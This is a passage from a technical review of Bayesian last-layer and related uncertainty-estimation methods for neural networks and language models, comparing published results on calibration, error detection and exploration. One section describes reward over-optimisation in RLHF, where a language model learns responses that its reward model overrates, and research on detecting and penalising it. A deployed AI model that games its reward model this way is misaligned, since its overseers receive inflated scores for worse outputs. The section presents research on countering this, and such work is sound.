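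The order of the classes can change when their logits have different variances. Logits of 2 and 1.8 with variances of 4.5 and 0.09 become 1.20 and 1.77, so the second class now ranks above the first. This happens only when the logits are close and their variances are very unequal, which seems to be rare.

*Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (Xiang, Li and Lu, 2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice common-sense questions. Adding last-layer Laplace left accuracy on the science dataset OpenBookQA at 86.7% and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.6 to 6.2 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, ECE fell from 17.0 to 8.4 points.

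For detecting errors, the more important effect of the correction is that it can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose one answer has a logit of 2 and a variance of 4.5, and another has a logit of 1.5 and a variance of 0.09. The correction lowers the first answer's confidence from 0.88 to 0.77 and the second's only from 0.82 to 0.81, so the second now ranks higher. Dividing every logit by the same constant could not change their order. A Bayesian last layer can therefore improve AUROC if the variance is higher for wrong answers.

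### Learning the distribution during training

Laplace takes whatever weights ordinary training produced and measures the curvature there. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, instead make the posterior's mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$ trainable. For regression with $T$ examples, their method, VBLL, maximises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\left[\log \mathcal N(y_t \mid \bar w^\top h_t, \sigma^2) - \frac{h_t^\top S h_t}{2\sigma^2}\right] - \frac{1}{T}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

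The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalises variance at the training inputs. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution $q$ is from the prior $p$. In directions without training data, only this term affects $S$, so the variance stays at its prior value.

In the two-dimensional example, this gives the same result as exact regression. For a direction with $n$ training examples, the terms that involve its variance $s$ add up to $-\tfrac12(n+1)s + \tfrac12\log s$, which is largest at $s = 1/(n+1)$. The variance is therefore 1/11 for ten examples and 1/2 for one.

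For classification, the expected log-probability has no exact formula, so Harrison and colleagues maximise a lower bound. In the softmax's denominator, they replace each class's mean logit $m_k$ with $m_k + \tfrac12 v_k$, because the average of $e^z$ over a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is $e^{m+v/2}$. The bound is never exact, so Xiang and colleagues compared it with an estimate from 50 random samples while training Llama-3.1-8B. The gap in the loss was 8.27 at the start, fell to 0.26 by step 50, and stayed below 0.35 until the comparison ended at step 400.

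The amount of extra computation depends on the form of the covariance matrix. With $C$ classes and $d$ features, a full matrix for each class takes about $Cd^2$ operations, and a diagonal one about $Cd$, the same order as an ordinary output layer. Users can train VBLL together with the network or fit it afterwards to frozen features. For a regression head, the prediction has an exact formula, but classification requires random samples of the logits. The library *probly* (2026) draws 100 samples per prediction. It uses full covariances for the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 and diagonal ones for ImageNet, which has many more classes.

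Harrison and colleagues tested VBLL on features from OPT-175B, a much larger model than most of this research uses. They took the last token's final-layer vector for each IMDB film review and trained classifiers on 10, 100, 1,000 or 25,000 reviews to identify whether a review was positive. With the smaller training sets, VBLL had significantly lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) and ECE than an ordinary multilayer perceptron. A Bayesian method should help most when there are few labels, because many settings of the weights are then plausible. The comparison did not include last-layer Laplace, so we can't tell from it whether the benefit required variational training.

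Xiang and colleagues make that comparison with PoLAR, a variant of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a small low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix, and PoLAR forces the directions in that low-rank matrix to be perpendicular. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Method, all with PoLAR | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Winogrande-Medium | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
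| Last-layer Laplace after ordinary training | 8.4 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| VBLL | 5.9 | 3.0 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| VBLL, then last-layer Laplace | 4.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The paper states that VBLL without the Laplace step is better calibrated than last-layer Laplace on every dataset, but its results show slightly worse calibration on Winogrande-Medium and BoolQ. VBLL's NLL was also higher on ARC-Challenge (0.64 against 0.61), OpenBookQA (0.41 against 0.39) and BoolQ (0.32 against 0.27). The combination of the two methods is more convincing, with the lowest ECE of the three on all four datasets and 88.4% accuracy on OpenBookQA, about the same as ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

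Prediction was also fast, taking 12 seconds on ARC-Easy, compared with 80 to 90 seconds for methods that place distributions over adapter weights throughout the model and so need several complete passes through it.

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that VBLL is too restrictive because its logits are Gaussian, which rules out skew and heavy tails, and because its classifiers can represent uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features. Last-layer Laplace has the same restrictions with an ordinary linear output layer.

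### Feature collapse and Gaussian-process layers

Two inputs with the same hidden state get the same uncertainty estimate, whatever the distribution over the output weights. Training a network to classify film reviews doesn't require it to give a chemistry paragraph and a positive review different hidden states. If it maps both to (1, 0), a problem called feature collapse, both get a variance of 0.09.

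The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) addresses it in two ways. Spectral normalisation limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix during training, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. In a network with residual connections, it also limits how much a layer can shrink them. If a block computes $x + f(x)$ and $f$ changes by at most a fraction $c < 1$ of any change in its input, then

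$$(1-c)\,\|x-x'\| \le \|(x+f(x)) - (x'+f(x'))\| \le (1+c)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Inputs that start apart therefore stay apart. SNGP also replaces the linear output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance depends on the distance to the training points. An exact Gaussian process with a Gaussian-shaped similarity function of width 1, fitted to the eleven training examples above, has a variance of 0.09 at (1, 0), the same as linear regression. At (−1, 0), its variance is 0.93, while linear regression still gives 0.09. At (0, 3), its variance is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, which is its value before training.

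According to Gillis and Trappenberg, SNGP matches the calibration and out-of-distribution detection of an ensemble of separately trained networks while using about as much computation as a single pass. The main drawback for language models is that spectral normalisation applies to the whole network during training, so users cannot simply add it to a finished model. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that single-pass methods of this kind are sensitive to architecture and training choices.

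Harrison and colleagues compared these output layers on Wide ResNet-28-10 image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from photographs of house numbers, which the model was not trained on.

| Output layer | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.80 |
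| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.83 |
| VBLL on frozen features | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.84 |
| VBLL trained with the network | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.85 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.85 |

Last-layer Laplace had the best calibration in the table on CIFAR-10 and by far the worst on CIFAR-100, where its ECE was twice the ordinary network's. It still improved the detection of unfamiliar images, so its variances can evidently help identify them even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

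Xiang and colleagues connect feature collapse in language models to LoRA. They find that LoRA's weight changes concentrate almost entirely in one direction, regardless of the rank the user allows, and argue that this maps different inputs into a narrow subspace. PoLAR is meant to prevent this. On Winogrande-Small with Llama-2-7B, VBLL had better accuracy, ECE and NLL with PoLAR than with LoRA or two other adapters.

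The explanation is less certain than the result. LoRA adds its change to pretrained weights that already separate many inputs, so a change in one direction does not necessarily make the features collapse. PoLAR also did not reliably improve calibration without a Bayesian layer. After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, ECE on ARC-Challenge was 17.0 points with PoLAR and 18.0 with LoRA, but on Winogrande-Medium it was 18.6 with PoLAR and 15.5 with LoRA.

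### Last-layer dropout and epinets

Dropout sets randomly chosen entries of a vector to zero, usually only during training. Last-layer dropout also does this to the hidden state at prediction time and measures how much the output varies. It requires only repeated passes through the output layer, not a curvature matrix.

However, this variation does not directly depend on how much training data the model has seen. If dropout removes each entry with probability $r$ and scales up the rest to compensate, the logit's variance is $\frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j (w_j h_j)^2$. Suppose the weights are 2 and 2/3. The logit is 2 at both (1, 0) and (0, 3), so with $r = 0.1$ the variance is 0.44 at both, whereas the variances in the regression example were 0.09 and 4.5. The data still have an indirect effect, because training with dropout influences the weights. Gillis and Trappenberg report that last-layer dropout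 clearly improves on an ordinary softmax but recovers only part of the benefit of using dropout throughout the network.

An epinet is a small extra network that takes the hidden state and a random vector $z$ and adds a correction to the ordinary prediction. Different values of $z$ give different predictions, and the spread of those predictions is the uncertainty estimate. The epinet has a fixed, randomly initialised part and a trainable part. During training, each example comes with a random $z$, so the trainable part learns to cancel the fixed part's variation on the training data. Training doesn't ensure this cancellation on unfamiliar inputs, so predictions there can still vary with $z$.

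Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, added an epinet to GPT-2. The epinet had one hidden layer of 256 units and a 32-dimensional $z$, with about 220,000 trainable weights alongside the model's 124 million. Unlike a linear Bayesian layer, an epinet can represent uncertainty that is nonlinear in the features. But it needs its own training, its behaviour may depend on the chosen architecture, and there is no formula like $h^\top S h$ to check it against.

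### The vocabulary problem

Most of these methods are easy to apply to a head with a few outputs but not to next-token prediction. The unembedding matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 525 million weights. A full covariance matrix would have an entry for every pair of weights, or about $2.8 \times 10^{17}$ entries, which would take up more than a million terabytes at four bytes each. Even VBLL, which keeps a separate covariance matrix for each output, would need about 2.2 trillion numbers, or 8.6 terabytes.

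One of two common shortcuts is a diagonal approximation, which keeps one variance per weight. It needs only 525 million numbers, but it ignores how the weights depend on one another. With the same prior and noise as before, ten regression examples at (1, 1) determine the sum of the two weights well but give no information about their difference. The exact variance is 0.10 at (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1). Keeping only the diagonal of the precision matrix gives 0.18 at both, so the estimated uncertainty is no higher in the unfamiliar direction than in the familiar one.

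A Kronecker approximation keeps more of this structure. For a softmax layer, each training token contributes

$$(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\otimes hh^\top$$

to the curvature, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The shortcut averages the two matrices separately over the training data and then combines the averages. This preserves correlations between hidden-state entries but loses information about which hidden states went with which predictions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden-state matrix has a manageable 16.8 million entries, but the vocabulary matrix has 16.4 billion and takes 66 gigabytes. With a head for four answer options, that second matrix has only 16 entries.

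Besides taking a lot of memory, the curvature is hard to compute because it is a sum over the training data, and a language model's pretraining data run to trillions of tokens that developers often do not release. A sum over a small substitute dataset would reflect how strongly that dataset constrains the weights, rather than how strongly the pretraining data do.

Most researchers therefore replace the unembedding matrix with a small head. Xiang and colleagues keep only the outputs for the possible answers and initialize the mean of each weight at its pretrained value. Others attach a new regression or reward head. The resulting variance measures uncertainty about how to map hidden states to a task's labels, so it does not directly measure uncertainty about facts in the model's free-text output.

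Almost no published work seems to give the full next-token head a Bayesian treatment. One related design, *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026), passes the hidden state of a small transformer through a probabilistic routing graph instead of the usual projection to vocabulary logits. This is a new output architecture, not a posterior over the unembedding matrix of an existing large model.

### Choosing what to try next

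A small head is enough when a model makes decisions and learns from their results. Felicioni and colleagues simulated a content moderator that decides whether to publish each comment. The reward is 1 for publishing a harmless comment, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one, and 0.5 for withholding any comment. Publishing therefore has the higher expected reward when the probability of toxicity is below one third.

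A greedy moderator always chooses the action with the higher predicted reward. If withholding has a known reward of 0.5 and unlucky early results leave the predicted reward for publishing at 0.4, the greedy moderator stops publishing and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Thompson sampling avoids this by drawing one set of weights from the posterior for each decision and choosing the action with the higher predicted reward under those weights. If the predicted reward for publishing has a standard deviation of 0.2, a moderator using Thompson sampling still publishes about 31% of the time. As it collects data, the standard deviation shrinks and it experiments less.

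The experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on four datasets of comments, tweets and film reviews. Each method had 20 runs of 100 steps, with 32 texts per step. Regret is the average shortfall from the best policy's reward, and Thompson sampling with last-layer Laplace had the lowest regret on all four datasets. Epinets were slightly behind, and both methods beat the greedy policy on all four. Dropout throughout the network was about level with the greedy policy on two datasets. Last-layer Laplace also did best with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL on the one dataset tested. A run with the smaller model took about 30 minutes for the greedy policy and up to 45 for Laplace.

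The comparison may favour Laplace somewhat. Felicioni and colleagues tuned its prior and noise variances, choosing the largest values among those that performed about equally well, to encourage exploration. They kept the dropout rate at its pretraining value in the main comparison, although that value performed best in a separate test on one dataset. The model's features changed after every step, while the curvature from earlier steps stayed in the sum, so the posterior was exact only within a single batch. It still guided exploration well enough, but that is a less demanding test than giving accurate probabilities.

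*Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization* (2025) applies VBLL to the similar problem of using a model to choose which candidates to test.

### Keeping a reward model honest

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained on human preferences. If training continues too long, the language model can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The predicted reward then keeps rising while the real quality falls, a problem known as over-optimisation.

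Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, detect this with the reward model's last-layer vector $e$ for a prompt and response. Their uncertainty score is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum includes every chosen and rejected response in the preference data and $b$ sets the width of the confidence interval. Apart from scaling, this is the standard deviation from Bayesian linear regression. After a one-off inversion of $M$, each score takes about $d^2$ operations.

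The formula may understate some of the uncertainty, because preference data only provide information about the difference between two rewards. If the chosen response is at (1, 1) and the rejected one at (1, 0), the comparison gives no information about the first weight, but $M$ still includes both responses as evidence about it. The paper's theoretical guarantee also assumes an infinitely wide network, so the experiments are a better test of the formula.

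The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter one, which stood in for human judgement. As training widened the gap between the two models' rewards, the uncertainty score generally rose too, on both the Anthropic HH dialogue dataset and the TL;DR summarisation dataset. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, particularly on TL;DR. Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate uncertainty in reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), and some use less compute by training several linear heads on one shared model.

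Zhang and colleagues then used the score during training. The simple way is to subtract a penalty from each response's reward. Their own method, AdvPO, assumes the worst reward weights within the confidence region. If $g$ is the difference between the average vector of the model's responses and that of a set of reference responses, the worst-case reward advantage is

$$\hat w^\top g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

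Suppose we use the eleven training vectors from the regression example and $b = 1$, and two policies each have a predicted advantage of 2. The policy with $g = (1, 0)$ has a worst-case advantage of 1.70. The one with $g = (0, 3)$ has a worst case of −0.12, so its apparent improvement could be an error in the reward model. Penalising the average vector is also more lenient than penalising each response separately. If half the responses differ from the reference by (0, 3) and half by (0, −3), each one would have a penalty of 2.12, but AdvPO's penalty is zero because the average difference is zero.

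For the final comparison, the researchers trained reward models on real human preferences and judged the responses using both GPT-4 and human labels. The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row.

| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
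| AdvPO vs PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |

AdvPO's large lead over PPO on TL;DR comes partly from the reference responses, since the lead was much smaller when PPO used them too. The first row is a more direct test of the uncertainty score, because the score is the only addition to PPO. Adding it helped on both datasets, though only modestly on Anthropic HH.

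## What is lost by treating only the last layer as uncertain?

A Bayesian last layer captures uncertainty about how to map the hidden state to an answer, but not about how to map the input to a hidden state. If other settings of the earlier weights fit the training data equally well but give a new input a different hidden state, the last-layer variance does not include that disagreement. In the published comparisons, this omission does little harm to error detection on familiar data when the prior is well chosen. The harm seems greater on unfamiliar inputs.

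### Doubt about the features

Suppose a network computes $f(x) = w(ax_1 + bx_2)$, where the hidden state is the single number $h = ax_1 + bx_2$. It is trained on ten examples, all at (1, 0), and ends up with $w = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Because $x_2$ is always zero in training, the data give no information about $b$, and weight decay keeps $b$ at zero.

To treat all the weights as uncertain, researchers often linearise the network, which means replacing it with a first-order approximation around the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

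$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\hat\theta) + J(x)(\theta - \hat\theta).$$

$J(x)$ contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. The result is Bayesian linear regression with $J(x)$ in place of $h$. Here $J(x) = (x_1, x_1, x_2)$, and the last-layer version keeps only the first entry. In the table, the prior precision and noise variance are both 1.

| New input | Hidden state | Last-layer variance | Full-network variance |
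|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| (1, 3) | 1 | 0.09 | 9.10 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |

The first two inputs show feature collapse. The full version gives them different uncertainties because a small change to $b$ would alter the prediction at (1, 3) but not at (1, 0).

### Two kernels and a theory of random networks

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions through their kernels, which measure the similarity of two inputs. The last-layer version has the conjugate kernel, $h(x)\cdot h(x')$, and the full-network version has the neural tangent kernel, $J(x)\cdot J(x')$. In the example these are $x_1x_1'$ and $2x_1x_1' + x_2x_2'$. Since $J$ includes $h$, the neural tangent kernel is the conjugate kernel plus terms from the earlier layers. With the same prior and noise, the full-network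 variance is therefore never lower than the last-layer variance. A larger variance isn't necessarily more useful, though, because users can change its size by rescaling the prior, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

The theoretical comparison uses the Bayes free energy, the negative log of the probability that the prior gives to the training labels. Lower is better. If $r$ is the vector of differences between the labels and the prior's mean prediction, $K$ the kernel matrix on the training data, $\lambda$ the prior precision and $\tau$ the noise variance, the free energy is

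$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\, r^\top (K+\lambda\tau I)^{-1} r + \frac12 \log\det(K+\lambda\tau I)$$

plus a term that does not depend on the kernel.

Wilson and colleagues worked out the limit of the free energy for a network with random weights as the width and the number of training examples grow in proportion. When the width is much larger than the number of examples, the conjugate kernel and the neural tangent kernel both reach the lowest possible free energy, about 1.42 per example, if the prior is well chosen and the noise variance is below 1. When the number of examples is much larger than the width, only the neural tangent kernel can reach this minimum, and the conjugate kernel's free energy grows without bound as the noise goes to zero.

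That exception covers many practical cases. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and was trained on about 1.28 million ImageNet images, over 600 per feature. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the disadvantage comes from the random weights. When they trained small networks, the conjugate kernel's free energy eventually fell below the neural tangent kernel's on synthetic data, small image datasets and several regression datasets.

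This check is weaker than it looks because it uses the trained network's own predictions as the prior's mean, so $r$ is close to zero and the determinant decides the result. Adding terms from the earlier layers can only increase the determinant, so the last-layer kernel automatically scores better at the same $\lambda$ and $\tau$. A kernel with no variance would score better still. The theorem also assumes that the labels are random noise unrelated to the inputs, so it can't show whether a network has learned the right features, and the experiments are better evidence.

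### The test on GPT-2

To sample from either version, Wilson and colleagues add random noise to the trained weights, then run gradient descent on the linearised model until it again matches the trained network's outputs on the training data. Repeating this gives a set of models whose predictions agree on the training data but can differ elsewhere, because gradient descent leaves the noise in place wherever the data do not constrain the weights.

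With the last layer alone, this procedure depends on early stopping. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 final features, and the film-review dataset IMDb has 25,000 training reviews. If the features varied in all 768 directions, a noise-free fit would fix every weight and leave no variance. In practice, the features of trained networks barely vary along many of these directions. Gradient descent makes almost no progress along them, so some of the noise survives if it stops early enough.

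The researchers fine-tuned this 124-million-parameter model to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used the variance of the predicted class's probability as the uncertainty score. The table gives the score's AUROC for detecting errors, with the standard deviation over five runs, and the computing resources each version required.

| Weights treated as uncertain | AUROC | Time | Memory |
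|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.823 ± 0.025 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |
| Full network | 0.842 ± 0.015 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |

Wilson and colleagues report no statistical difference in AUROC between the last-layer and full-network versions, but with only five runs, the data are compatible with anything from a slight last-layer advantage to a full-network advantage of about 0.05. The savings in time and memory are much clearer. They did not test the model's ordinary top probability as a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether either version improves on it.

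It is also a narrow test of language modelling, because the task has only two labels and fine-tuning adapts the features to distinguish them. A model that generates free text on subjects barely covered in its training could depend far more on poorly learned features.

### Errors and unfamiliar images

The image experiments cover eight combinations of network and dataset. For detecting errors on familiar images, last-layer uncertainty had a higher AUROC than full-network uncertainty in five of the eight, whether the score was variance or mutual information. On CIFAR-100 with the variance score, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the full network.

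The full network detected unfamiliar images better in seven of the eight combinations with mutual information and in six with variance. The table gives the AUROC with mutual information for the six combinations that used a ResNet. The last column is for a deep ensemble of separately trained networks.

| Training images | Last layer | Full network | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
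| FashionMNIST | 0.975 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| SVHN | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 0.918 | 0.895 | not run |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that neither linearised version is consistently better. That is fair for errors, but the full network has a small and fairly regular advantage on unfamiliar images. This fits the original objection, since an unfamiliar input is more likely to depend on weights that the training data did not determine.

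The ensembles scored highest in all five rows where the researchers ran them, but they were not always best at detecting errors. They also took much longer. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble took almost 48 hours, the full-network version under eight minutes and the last-layer version 34 seconds, not counting the training of the original network.

Both linearised versions start from one set of trained weights, so even the full version considers only small changes to the features that this network learned. Members of an ensemble can learn different features. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work that attributes the strong performance of ensembles to separately trained networks settling in distinct low-loss regions. The results from Wilson and colleagues support the claim that accounting for small changes to one network's features adds little to error detection. This is narrower than their suggestion that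 epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves.

Two papers from 2026 describe the results of an older image-classification paper, *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (Brosse and colleagues, 2020), differently, so it does not settle the matter. Wilson and colleagues say it found that a last-layer approach performs comparably to a full Bayesian neural network. Gillis and Trappenberg cite it for the point, mentioned earlier, that last-layer dropout recovers only part of the benefit of full-network dropout. Neither description gives figures, and the two may refer to different comparisons.

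### Why Laplace-LoRA seems to disagree

The strongest apparent evidence against treating only the last layer as uncertain comes from Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six sets of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, with LoRA adapters on the attention layers' query and value matrices and on the output layer. They then applied a Laplace approximation either to all the adapters or only to the output layer's adapter.

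In their main comparison, they chose the prior precision using only the training data, by maximising the Laplace estimate of the evidence. On small Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, ECE was 31.2 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, 22.8 with the last-layer version and 2.1 with all adapters. On medium Winogrande, the figures were 23.0, 22.6 and 7.4, so the last-layer version barely helped.

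They also chose the prior using held-out validation data, at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The table compares the two settings by NLL.

| Task | Last layer, prior from training data | All adapters, prior from training data | Last layer, prior from validation data | All adapters, prior from validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-Small | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
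| ARC-Challenge | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande-Medium | 1.45 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The average gap falls from 0.37 to 0.03. With the validation data, each version also has the lower ECE on three of the six tasks. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from a poorly chosen prior for the last layer, which left its variance too small to correct the overconfidence.

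The checkpoint changed along with the prior, but the checkpoint change is unlikely to be the main reason. On Winogrande-Medium, ordinary fine-tuning had an NLL of 1.51 in the main comparison and 2.43 at the checkpoint chosen with validation data. In the second case, the last-layer version started from a more overconfident model and still reached an NLL of 0.56.

This resolves much of the conflict with Wilson and colleagues. They mostly measured AUROC, which depends little on the overall size of the variance, and when they measured likelihood or calibration, they tuned that size on held-out data. Yang and colleagues measured calibration and likelihood, which are much worse when the variance is too small everywhere.

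Applying Laplace to all the adapters still has a small advantage. In this test, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant tuned on the validation data, had an average NLL of 0.60, about the same as last-layer Laplace. Using all the adapters reduced it to 0.57.

### Which weights count as the last layer

The "last layer" in Yang and colleagues' experiments is not the complete output matrix. With LoRA's low-rank addition to the fixed matrix, the logit for answer $c$ is

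$$z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c^\top A h,$$

where $A$ reduces the 4,096 entries of $h$ to eight and $b_c$ has eight weights for that answer. The Laplace approximation covers only $A$ and $b_c$. The similarity between two inputs for the same answer becomes

$$(Ah)\cdot(Ah') + \|b_c\|^2\, h\cdot h',$$

while a standard Bayesian last layer has simply $h\cdot h'$. Doubt about $b_c$ responds only to the eight numbers in $Ah$. Doubt about $A$ responds to the whole hidden state, but its size depends on the trained weights $b_c$, which can be small.

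This restriction may explain why the last-layer version needed a different prior. It can't explain the whole gap, because the last-layer version came close to the full set of adapters after validation. The "full" version also leaves out most of the network, since the original weights stay fixed and the feed-forward sublayers have no adapters.

The results under distribution shift have the same problem with the prior. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the science questions of OpenBookQA and tested it on health questions. ECE was 34.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.5 with the last-layer version and 17.9 with all adapters. But with this prior, the last-layer version lowered ECE only from 16.1 to 15.8 on OpenBookQA itself, so its poor result on health questions may have little to do with unfamiliar features.

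LoRA also weakens the computational argument for treating only the last layer as uncertain. Collecting the curvature for all adapters added about 1% to 5% to the memory needed for fine-tuning and roughly 10% to the time. Yang and colleagues collected it ten times, and estimate that doing so once would add about 1% to the time. Prediction is still slower than when only the last layer is uncertain, because the linearised model needs derivatives with respect to every adapter.

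*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise. According to Wilson and colleagues, the method uses a low-rank transformation between the last-layer features and the full set of derivatives to build new features, which should include uncertainty from the earlier layers. If the new features are a function of $h$ alone, they can correct the size of the variance but not a complete feature collapse. In the example at the start, the closest match to $(x_1, x_1, x_2)$ that $h$ can provide on the training data is $(h, h, 0)$. The variance at (1, 0) rises from 0.09 to 0.10, as in the full version, but (1, 3) has the same hidden state, so it also gets 0.10 instead of 9.10.

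### Leaving out one part of the network

Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, tested which layers matter when estimating uncertainty. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward sublayer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, Bayesian-MoE, applies a Laplace approximation to each expert's second weight matrix. They fine-tuned two models on OpenBookQA and excluded one quarter of the layers at a time from the approximation. ECE is in percentage points.

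| Layers left out | Qwen1.5-MoE: ECE | Qwen1.5-MoE: NLL | DeepSeekMoE-16B: ECE | DeepSeekMoE-16B: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 13.5 | 0.89 | 15.2 | 1.10 |
| Second quarter | 9.6 | 0.75 | 10.1 | 0.83 |
| Third quarter | 7.9 | 0.70 | 8.7 | 0.75 |
| Last quarter | 6.6 | 0.65 | 7.1 | 0.69 |
| None (main results) | 5.8 | 0.60 | 5.9 | 0.6 |

Excluding the first quarter did the most damage in both models, and Dialameh and colleagues infer that early experts contain more information about uncertainty. Another possible explanation is that early weights produce more of the total variance, because changes to them pass through every later block. Excluding them could then make the variance too small, as with the poorly chosen prior in Laplace-LoRA. Retuning the prior after each exclusion would help distinguish the two explanations.

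The test also provides little evidence about a Bayesian last layer itself. It does not treat the output matrix as uncertain, and it removes the last quarter of the layers instead of using only that quarter. The results have no error bars.

The paper's baseline results for Qwen1.5-MoE are another reason for caution about its comparisons with other methods. On the five tasks the two papers share, nearly all of these results are identical to those that Yang and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B. Two different models would be very unlikely to agree to the last digit on so many measurements, so the claimed improvements over the baselines are unreliable for Qwen1.5-MoE. The layer comparison does not use these baselines.

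### A regression for every layer

In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) model every layer without putting a distribution over the language model's own weights. They train Bayesian linear regressions to predict how each entry of the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. They train one set on questions the model answered correctly and another on questions it answered incorrectly. For a new question, the log ratio of the two predicted probabilities shows which set fits better. A sparse classifier then combines up to 100 of these ratios into one score.

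The test used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, with the top token probability as the baseline. The other rows give the AUROC of a classifier that combines that probability with the additional signal.

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token probability | 0.8089 | 0.6498 | 0.7905 | 0.7430 |
| With raw hidden states | 0.8112 | 0.8289 | 0.7947 | 0.7694 |
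| With Bayesian regressions | 0.8119 | 0.8291 | 0.7948 | 0.7700 |
| With ordinary regressions | 0.8124 | 0.8297 | 0.7943 | 0.7723 |

Most of the improvement comes from access to the hidden states. The Bayesian regressions add less than 0.001 to the raw values for every model, and ordinary regressions do about as well. This is unsurprising, because almost 100,000 training questions leave little doubt about the weights of a linear regression. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Bayesian score alone had an AUROC of 0.8070, slightly below that of the top token probability. The large gain on Qwen3-8B is due in large part to an unusually weak baseline.

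Dakhmouche and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for semantic entropy. They got those results with an ordinary sparse probe on the activations, so the results are not evidence for Bayesian regressions either.

### Is the error in the features or in their use?

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) seems to take the opposite view to Wilson and colleagues. It bounds a model's epistemic uncertainty by the distance between its hidden state and that of an ideal model, whose predictions stand in for the true distribution.

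Such a bound follows in a few steps. Let $p^*$ be the ideal model's distribution and $p$ the actual model's. The cross-entropy between them splits into an aleatoric and an epistemic part:

$$-\sum_i p_i^*\log p_i = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^*\|p).$$

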